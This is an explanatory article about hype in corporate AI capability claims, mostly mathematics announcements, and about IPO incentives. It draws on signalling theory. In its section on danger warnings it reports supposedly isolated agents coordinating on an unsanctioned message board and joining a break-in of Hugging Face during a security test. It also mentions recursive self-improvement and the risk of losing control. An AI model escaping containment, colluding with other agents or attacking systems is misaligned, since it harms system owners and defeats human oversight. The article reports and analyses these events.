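# Hype in corporate AI capability claims, and how funders and governments decide whether to trust them

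## What counts as hype in an AI capability claim?

A capability claim is a public statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make these claims in press releases, blog posts, research papers and interviews, usually when they present a new model, the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT. Most of the customers, journalists, investors, civil servants and research funders who read these claims cannot test an unreleased model themselves, so they have to decide how much to believe.

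AI companies pay for much of their computing through funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to a group of investors. The share price implies a value for the whole company, and that value depends heavily on what the investors expect its systems to do. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before an American IPO, the company files a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The S-1 describes the business, its accounts and its risks, and the company is legally liable for false statements in it.

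Research funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, are the government agencies and charities that pay scientists to do research. They have limited budgets, so if they believe AI will soon do a certain kind of work, they may stop paying people to do it.

Many of the boldest claims of 2025 and 2026 concern mathematics. An open problem is a precise mathematical question whose answer nobody knows. Some are famous questions that specialists have failed to answer for a century, while others appeared in an old paper that hardly anyone read. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems, and a score reflects performance on that kind of task. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program, most often Lean, has verified every step. This removes doubt about the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement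 matches the question mathematicians were asking.

### Exaggeration without a lie

The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype in science communication as exaggerating the benefits of a theory, treatment or technology, or the evidence for those benefits, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not warrant. On this definition, a story can be hype even if every sentence in it is true. Her main example is a 2016 Washington Post story about stem cells for stroke patients, which described researchers as "stunned" and reported that a 71-year-old wheelchair user was walking again. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and its design could test only safety. The reporter mentioned the trial's size and purpose, but readers who know little about clinical trials would still have concluded that the treatment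 worked.

Leaving out evidence can also create hype. Most news stories about platelet-rich plasma, an injection popular with athletes, quoted celebrities who felt better after it. The stories never claimed that trials supported it for sports injuries, but they omitted that several trials had found no good evidence of a benefit.

Any useful scientific statement goes somewhat beyond the data, so exaggeration alone doesn't make a claim hype. For Intemann, whether a statement goes too far depends on two value judgments, about what its audience needs from it and how much evidence is enough given the consequences of being wrong. Experts can discount an enthusiastic sentence in a grant application, but the same sentence may be hype in a briefing for a minister. Wrongly believing that a model can do research mathematics has few consequences for a hobbyist, but serious ones if it leads a ministry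 to close a doctoral programme.

An AI capability claim is hype when it leads its audience to believe more than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it is true. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a narrower definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which fits false statements better than misleading true ones.

Intemann reserves "hype" for optimism and calls the pessimistic version alarmism. For example, in 1995 American news services correctly reported that some studies had linked certain blood-pressure drugs to a 60% higher risk of heart attack. They left out that the risk mainly concerned people who already had heart disease, and some patients stopped taking their medicine. Discussions of AI also need a third term, understatement, for a claim or report that leads its audience to believe less than the evidence supports,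 such as one that makes a system look weaker than it is. Both sceptics and companies can make understatements. A warning that a model is terrifyingly powerful may be both alarmism about its danger and hype about its power.

Hype, unlike fraud, does not require a deliberate falsehood. Intemann's example of fraud is Theranos, the blood-testing company that made up what its device could do. AI washing, which means misleading investors or customers about whether or how well a product uses AI, can also be fraud.

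An honest error is a claim that the evidence supported at the time but that later proved wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen others that had needed repairs, and they described such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. A gap in a proof isn't hype if careful people missed it and then corrected it in public.

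A forecast can also fail without having been hype. If a company gives its model a 60% chance of proving some theorem by June and explains why, it has told its audience how unsure it is. Promises with no deadline are harder to judge, because no one can ever show that they failed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses "deep hype" for long-running promises of a transformed civilisation that stretch "into an undefined future".

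### "Our model solved ten open problems on its own"

Suppose a company truthfully reports that its model solved ten open problems. That means the problems were open, the model produced a correct answer to each, and nobody typed in a hint.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the general form of an AI capability claim: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each "some" stands for a detail to be specified. The company in the example has left out most of these details, and a hopeful reader will assume generous ones.

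One form of hype is reporting successes without the attempt count, which is the number of problems or runs the company tried to get them. An announcement of ten successes reads the same whether the company gave the model 20 problems, a 50% success rate, or 1,000 problems, a 1% success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call evidence of this kind "a numerator without a denominator".

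Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows how much a capability claim depends on whether failed attempts are counted. It has 68 unsolved questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must settle each one with a Lean proof. In September 2026 they gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The two successful runs cost $218 and $247, so "AI solves two open problems for under $500" would have been a truthful headline. Counting the 66 failures, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Further attempts, less systematic and with bigger budgets, raised the total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. Two of the five were solved in only one run out of three, so an honest count of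 attempts has to include repeated runs as well as problems.

Failures also take up human time when no machine checks the answers. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported every stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia's own checker let 212 answers through. People could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős had meant, and only five of those seemed to be new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open. A 1% success rate is poor if experts must read the failures, but possibly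 excellent if the proof checker Lean rejects them.

Companies differ in whether they disclose how many problems they attempted, and OpenAI has done so for one release but not another. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented "a selection of ten results" and put the cost of the computing needed to find them at roughly $2,000, but gave no count of attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For its October release, OpenAI reported attempting about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release's 372 results therefore represent a success rate of about 9%. By Leech and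 colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of those results, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

A claim that an AI solved an "open" problem can overstate the novelty of the result. In the public database of Erdős problems, run by *FrontierMath Erdős* co-author Thomas Bloom, "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, according to Feng and colleagues. That is much weaker than what the word suggests, which is that experts tried to solve the problem and failed. One of Aletheia's 13 problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the school mathematics olympiad.

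A company can report a new result but describe it somewhat inaccurately. In its August post OpenAI wrote that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Mathematicians then pointed out that two of the most exciting proofs drew on ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI changed the wording, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The theorems still counted as advances, but a funder would get a very different idea of what the model did if told that nobody had made progress for ten years than if told that only the last piece was missing.

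**Overstated autonomy.** Autonomy is how much of a result the AI produced without people choosing the problem, giving hints, selecting among answers or repairing them. A model said to have solved a problem "on its own" may have had no hints but still had help in the other ways. OpenAI says that in the August release the model generated the mathematical arguments and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. At Google DeepMind, people sorted Aletheia's answers and rewrote the surviving ones, keeping the logic, so the paper's title includes the word "semi-autonomous". The conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős* are closer to what a reader imagines, because the model works in a sealed environment with no network access or human guidance, though Bloom picked the problems. Outsiders can hardly judge how autonomous the October results were, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

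The ten problems may be an unrepresentative test, drawn from an area of mathematics that suits the model. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their list is heavily biased towards the favourite topics of Erdős and Bloom, and seven of the problems concern a single kind of number set. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, warns readers not to treat it as a sample from all fields of mathematics.

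The benchmark may also understate a system's ability, because a system may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. First Proof is an independent evaluation, meaning that people outside the developer's control design and score it. Working mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had never published. Expert referees passed at least one AI answer on seven of the ten, and the answers came from models that were public by 28 May 2026. Four older systems together therefore solved 70% of one set of research problems, while a newer system solved 3% of another. Both figures are accurate, so a press officer could truthfully cite either.

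When a company has shown only that its AI can prove theorems, readers tend to infer that it is brilliant in general. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians on AI, explicitly objects to this inference. The inference might be correct, but it needs its own evidence, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A program can check a formal proof at once, and few answers in medicine or policy can be checked that way.

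**From tasks to whole jobs.** Besides solving problems, research mathematicians choose the questions, train students, and judge and explain other people's work. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often harder than proving them. Even if a model solved every problem in the benchmark, the claim that "we need fewer mathematicians" would still need a separate argument.

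### The date of the claim

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke later described the work accurately as locating previously published solutions to ten problems.

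Results from the next ten months should change a fair reader's view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in January 2026 AI systems were producing proofs of several Erdős problems, some already settled in the literature and others open but minor. By August OpenAI had ten results with Lean certificates, several on Erdős problems famous in their fields. Bloom, the critic from the previous October, wrote with Adamczewski in September that AI solutions to three such problems, including the unit distance conjecture that an OpenAI model had disproved in May, were "a watershed moment".

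Weil's sentence about GPT-5 is still false, but later models have since done what he said AI could do. Anyone who now quotes Bloom's rebuke as proof that AI cannot solve open problems is understating what AI can do. GPT-6 Astra's 3% will also become an understatement. That figure comes from one pre-release model in September 2026, with a single attempt at each problem and a $300 limit.

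## Why would a company overstate what its AI can do, or understate it?

An AI company chooses which details to leave out of its capability claims, and a great deal of money depends on that choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. At that day's highest price, the company was worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In the third quarter it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). That valuation was about 30 times a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so buyers were mostly paying for what Claude might do and earn later.

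Anthropic needs people to keep expecting a lot, because it can pay for the computing it has committed to buy only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying money. Rijo put those commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Staff have a similar interest, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A researcher who writes the blog post about a new model may own shares whose price depends on how readers respond to the post.

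The sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that AI hype "is effectively premised on fear of missing out," with managers worrying that competitors will leave them behind and teachers worrying that they are failing their students. A manager with that worry may buy an AI product before finding out whether it works.

Companies then have to respond to their rivals' advances. In October 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown "only" 45% in three months, and blamed this partly on OpenAI's impressive Astra model (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If growth that fast is disappointing, a company is under pressure to respond quickly to a competitor's breakthrough.

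Overstating is also risky. Customers can try a released model within hours, and a false claim about a checkable result can be refuted in a day or two, as Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems was. Companies are therefore most tempted to overstate what outsiders cannot check, such as an unreleased model, work inside the company, or predictions for next year.

### Talk, signals and silence

Economists have studied for decades what people can learn from a speaker who knows more than they do and wants something from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the speaker loses nothing by making a claim and nobody can check it, which economists call cheap talk.

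Suppose an AI model's true ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. Investors want to believe the true number, but the company wants them to believe a number 5 points higher. Exact announcements then fail, because a company with a 60 would announce 65, investors would learn to subtract 5, and the company would start announcing 70. Vague announcements can still be credible. With a bias of 5 points, the most informative outcome in Crawford and Sobel's model has three messages, which might be "weak" for abilities up to about 13, "decent" for 13 to 47, and "strong" for anything above 47.

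The boundary between "decent" and "strong" falls at the score where the company gains nothing by switching words. A company whose AI scores 47 out of 100 would like investors to believe the score is about 52. Investors guess 30 if they hear "decent" and 73 if they hear "strong", and both guesses are about equally far from 52. "Strong" covers every score above 47, which is more than half the scale, so it carries the least information. If the company wants investors to overestimate the score by more than 25 points, its announcements carry no information.

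For AI, the model predicts that companies will use many broad superlatives and few precise numbers when nobody can check their claims. It also implies that an admission of weakness is more informative than a boast. But the investors in the model know exactly how biased the company is and correct for it, so on average they don't overestimate its AI. Hype works only on an audience that corrects too little. *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds listeners who take messages at face value, and finds that speakers inflate their messages and deceive those listeners. A fund manager who reads fifty AI announcements a month probably corrects by roughly the right amount, but a civil servant who reads one a year may not.

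Some announcements are hard to fake. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer, and any other worker is worth 1. Each unit of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1. If employers pay 2 to workers with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to the rest, able workers spend 0.75 on schooling to earn 1 more. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the schooling. Employers can then identify able workers by their schooling, even if it teaches nothing.

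A machine-checked proof is an extreme example of such a signal. A company can easily publish the Lean file if its model has found a proof, and cannot do so otherwise. Letting outsiders choose the test problems works similarly. Spence's argument predicts that companies with strong results will seek out such evidence, and readers can reasonably trust a claim less if it lacks evidence that the company could easily have supplied.

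Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) are about companies that may keep quiet but cannot lie. Suppose five companies' models scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each model scored the average, 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 publish. The average among the silent companies is now 40, so the company with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its model scored lowest.

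On this reasoning, buyers should treat it as a bad sign when a company doesn't say how many attempts its AI made. OpenAI gave that number for its October mathematics release but not for the August one, so a reader who applied the reasoning strictly would infer that the August success rate was unflattering.

Inferring bad news from a company's silence has limits, because it assumes that publishing costs nothing and that everyone knows the company has the number. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that when disclosure is costly, companies with middling news keep quiet as well as those with bad news. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that companies can also stay silent when the audience suspects they may have nothing to disclose. Both conditions apply to AI companies. Publishing a list of failed attempts, for example, might tell rivals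 where not to spend their computing. Readers should therefore lower their estimate when a company is silent, but not assume the worst.

### Does the AI label bring in money?

John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a funding application for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956, as the linguist Emily Bender recounts (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). She argues that the phrase still refers to no coherent set of technologies. In a National Geographic article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she said that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

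The best-known evidence that the AI label helps companies raise money dates from 2019, when MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. It found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to the product, and that start-ups in the AI category raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology start-ups. Many of the 40% had never claimed to be AI companies, because outside data providers had often applied the label. The label also may not explain the larger funding rounds, since companies that really build AI need more computing and more expensive staff.

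The internet boom provided a cleaner test of how a label affects share prices. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied listed companies that changed their names to dotcom names. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain did not depend on how much of the business was on the internet.

Investors also responded to the expected uses of AI. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert, Miao Ben Zhang and a colleague ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in companies with more of this work returned 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in companies with less, without the companies needing to announce anything.

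By 2025 AI companies were taking about half of all venture capital invested worldwide, according to the data company Crunchbase. Listed companies were also writing about AI in their legal filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports to the US securities regulator and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic. Warning of AI risks in an annual report is also an easy way for a company to tell shareholders that it is using AI.

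These numbers show that money follows expectations about AI. Only the dotcom study comes close to separating the effect of a company's name from the effect of its business, and it is about internet companies. By 2026 the large AI companies had working products, so paying a premium for their AI isn't evidence that investors were gullible.

### The 2026 listing season

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice was brief, as the securities rule it cited requires, and did not include the price or number of shares.

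Three days later Anthropic published a much bolder text, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and wrote that it could do enormous good and also "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Fortune (2026) reported the most widely repeated figures: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune also noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to list its shares.

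The essay contained caveats that a hurried reader would miss. Anthropic rated Claude's code as roughly equal in quality to human code, after rating it somewhat worse in late 2025. According to The Decoder, the company also thought the true productivity gain was a bit lower than reported and cited research showing that developers overestimate such gains.

On 8 June, OpenAI announced its own confidential filing to go public, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic (2026), *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It had not decided when to list its shares (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed to go public (Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic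 warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

OpenAI then put off its listing, and the public explanations differed. On 29 June Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, relayed reports that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. On 12 September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and said he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wrote that markets were not the reason for the delay.

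Giving up a stock market listing for safety would be a costly signal in Spence's sense. But if OpenAI also expected to list at a higher price in 2027, the delay cost it much less, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. As of early December 2026, OpenAI remained private.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), made public on 26 October, carries the standard notice that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. So the regulator does not endorse the capability claims in an S-1, although legal liability makes false claims riskier there than in a blog post.

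Anthropic stated in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). The increase from eight times in June to 45 times in October mixes two measures, code per quarter and daily contributions per engineer respectively. Both measure the volume of code, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, so 45 times as much code need not mean 45 times as much useful software. An investor who assumed it did would believe more than the evidence supports.

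Anthropic also had to tell investors whether it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that speeds up AI progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That wording suits investors, who learn that the company expects faster progress, and regulators, who learn that it does not think today's models have caused it. It may also simply be accurate. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had concluded days earlier that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

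Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offer price was $83, the first trade was at $111.50, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News. By the close the price had fallen to just over $97, still 17% above the offer (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Claude did not change during the day's trading, and a price that moves this much on opinion alone gives a company reason to care about every announcement.

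The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so outside shareholders cannot use their votes to make them promise more. This reduces the pressure to overstate somewhat, but the founders still need a high share price to pay staff and raise money.

### Are warnings of danger advertising?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender think that AI, unlike ordinary products, sells better when its maker says it might escape and cause a catastrophe. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published on 22 September 2026, they review several months of announcements. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model found software vulnerabilities better than most security experts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, after which Anthropic and Meta disclosed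 similar incidents. Anthropic and then OpenAI announced mathematical breakthroughs. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned, warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

According to Gebru and Bender, experts who looked closely found poor security behind the hacking and less novelty in the mathematics than advertised. They argue that phrases such as "rogue model" advertise the product by implying that it is powerful, and also shift blame to the model from the company that built it and chose how to test it.

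In an interview on 1 October, Gebru added a political motive for overstatement. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her as saying that executives are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobby to police themselves and so avoid existing laws on faulty products. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls its own regulation. Two days earlier, the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar case, pointing out that the people who predict disaster most loudly are building the systems they warn about.

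Both the timing and the form of the June warnings support the argument. A company that calls for everyone to pause gives up nothing unless everyone agrees. Anthropic's commitment did not go much further. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the company would not slow down alone.

Poor security and capable agents can both help explain the Hugging Face break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI was responsible for failing to contain the agents, but it did not invent their behaviour for publicity.

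The argument about mathematics has held up less well. Some of the summer's wording did exaggerate how new the results were, and OpenAI corrected one such passage. But the proofs of famous problems that followed in October and November make the results hard to dismiss as marketing.

Another reply is that many of the people giving the warnings believe them. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale and the story of self-improving machines as a trope dating from the 1960s. Yet he writes that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think humanity's fate depends on who wins the race, and he blames that belief for reckless experiments. On his account the warnings are sincere, which counts against the idea of a deliberate strategy, although they can still work as advertising. Coxon's resignation also fits poorly with the marketing theory, because he told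 people to fear his former employer, and staff who leave a start-up before it goes public usually forfeit any shares they have not yet earned.

If talk of danger helped sell shares, Anthropic would have put plenty of it in its S-1, which is written for people buying shares. This is a rough test, but Mowshowitz, who believes the dangers are real, found that the S-1 mentioned existential risk only briefly and that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. He accused Anthropic of downplaying the danger "quite a lot". The amendment that Rijo described in early November added text on AI safety, but risk disclosures in a prospectus mainly protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of a sales pitch.

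However, Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. In June the company had presented the same prospect as a reason for the world to consider pausing. Gebru and Bender are right that the frightening capability and the product for sale are the same thing. But nobody can determine whether Claude can do these things by looking at the motives of the people who describe it.

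### Reasons to understate

A company that advertises a dangerous ability creates evidence against itself. If it has said publicly that its model can break into computer systems and the model then does so, an injured party can argue that the company foresaw the harm. Talk of rogue models may shift blame away from a company in the press, as Gebru and Bender suggest, but it may increase the company's responsibility in court. Investors can also sue over exaggerated claims about sales and products in an S-1, so lawyers tone them down.

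Regulation can also give a company a reason to understate what its AI can do, because rules often apply only above some level of capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and it imposes extra duties on that developer. The developer can contest this presumption, most naturally by arguing that the model is less capable than it looks. A company's own safety policy can create the same incentive, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold commits the company to slower or more expensive precautions.

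Detailed evidence of success can also help competitors. A developer that reveals which training method worked, or how much its models speed up research, tells rivals where to invest. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's rate of progress. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, and a company may have both motives for redacting the same paragraph.

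Executives of companies listed on a stock exchange also have a reason to prefer expectations they can beat, because shareholders punish companies that miss them. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki (2004) found that analysts tend to begin the year too optimistic and end it slightly too pessimistic. The pattern was strongest where the company or its managers were about to sell shares after the results. If Anthropic lists on an exchange, it will have reason to promise a lot about the distant future and fairly little about the next quarter.

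## Which announcements about AI and mathematics held up?

AI companies and their staff have announced mathematical results every few months since July 2024. One prominent announcement was discredited within days because the solutions it credited to an AI model had already been published. The mathematics in the others was correct, apart from a few proofs in a batch of 372. Outsiders argued instead about how new the results were, how much of the work people had done, and whose ideas the AI had used. In one case they also disputed whether the AI had solved the problem that mathematicians cared about.

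### Olympiad medals, 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its answers in Lean, so a program checked every step, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers by the competition's rules.

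The score held up, but the comparison with pupils was too favorable to the systems. DeepMind disclosed further down its announcement that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and that the systems had worked on some of them for up to three days. Outsiders could confirm the proofs, but they could not reproduce AlphaProof during the almost sixteen months before Nature published its methods in detail in November 2025.

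In July 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind both reported scoring 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Their language models read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the pupils' time limit, which DeepMind's systems had not done the year before. But OpenAI's proofs were marked by three former medallists whom it had chosen, while DeepMind's were marked by the competition's own coordinators. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had respected the organisers' wish to let the pupils celebrate first. OpenAI's Noam Brown said an organiser had asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so.

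Both scores held up, but the medal could still mislead buyers. The version of DeepMind's model that Google sold to subscribers that August was faster but reached only bronze in Google's own tests. Olympiad problems are also puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* points out, so a gold medal did not show that a model could do research. Mathematicians who had dismissed these models as too error-prone did start experimenting with them because of the medal.

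### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The claim failed without anyone having to check a proof, because GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. It had still searched the literature well. Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references".

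A better example of AI-assisted research dates from the same month. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a fast way to find the lowest point of a function, which resembles walking downhill with lengthening strides. Nobody had proved that the walker always settles at the bottom instead of swinging back and forth across it. Ernest Ryu, a colleague of Pak's, used ChatGPT to prove a simplified version in about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs, so he picked out the correct parts and fed them back. The theorem was new and true, but ChatGPT needed an expert to check its work throughout. Ryu later took a job at OpenAI.

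In November 2025 Terence Tao and three colleagues, two of them at DeepMind, published results for all 67 problems on which they had tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Few companies have since reported their failures so plainly. Tao told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

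### The summer of 2026

Suppose you place n points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that with a suitably scaled grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01, once n is large enough.

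In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in which more than n raised to that exponent pairs are exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, and Gowers called it a "milestone". According to *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (ypyl, 2026), OpenAI claimed this was the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. With extra computing, the model found the proof again in up to 48% of attempts.

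That 48% makes it unlikely that the model just got lucky. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other problems, because OpenAI was rerunning a problem it already knew the model could solve.

The result was also new, although people have argued about how much originality it took. Most mathematicians had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. The model tried to prove him wrong, using algebraic number theory, a distant area of mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, argues that a number theorist who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. Nobody can test that, but no number theorist had published one in eighty years.

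*The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in July, days before the largest congress in mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Fable model refuted the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. The conjecture concerned when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. Checking the counterexample took little more than some algebra, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's word.

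OpenAI's ten results followed in August. The theorems held up, but OpenAI had to correct its account of the problems' history after a dispute. The Lean certificates could not have prevented that dispute, because Lean does not check whether a proof cites its sources.

### Navier–Stokes: a correct proof of a disputed question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time, which they call a blowup. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

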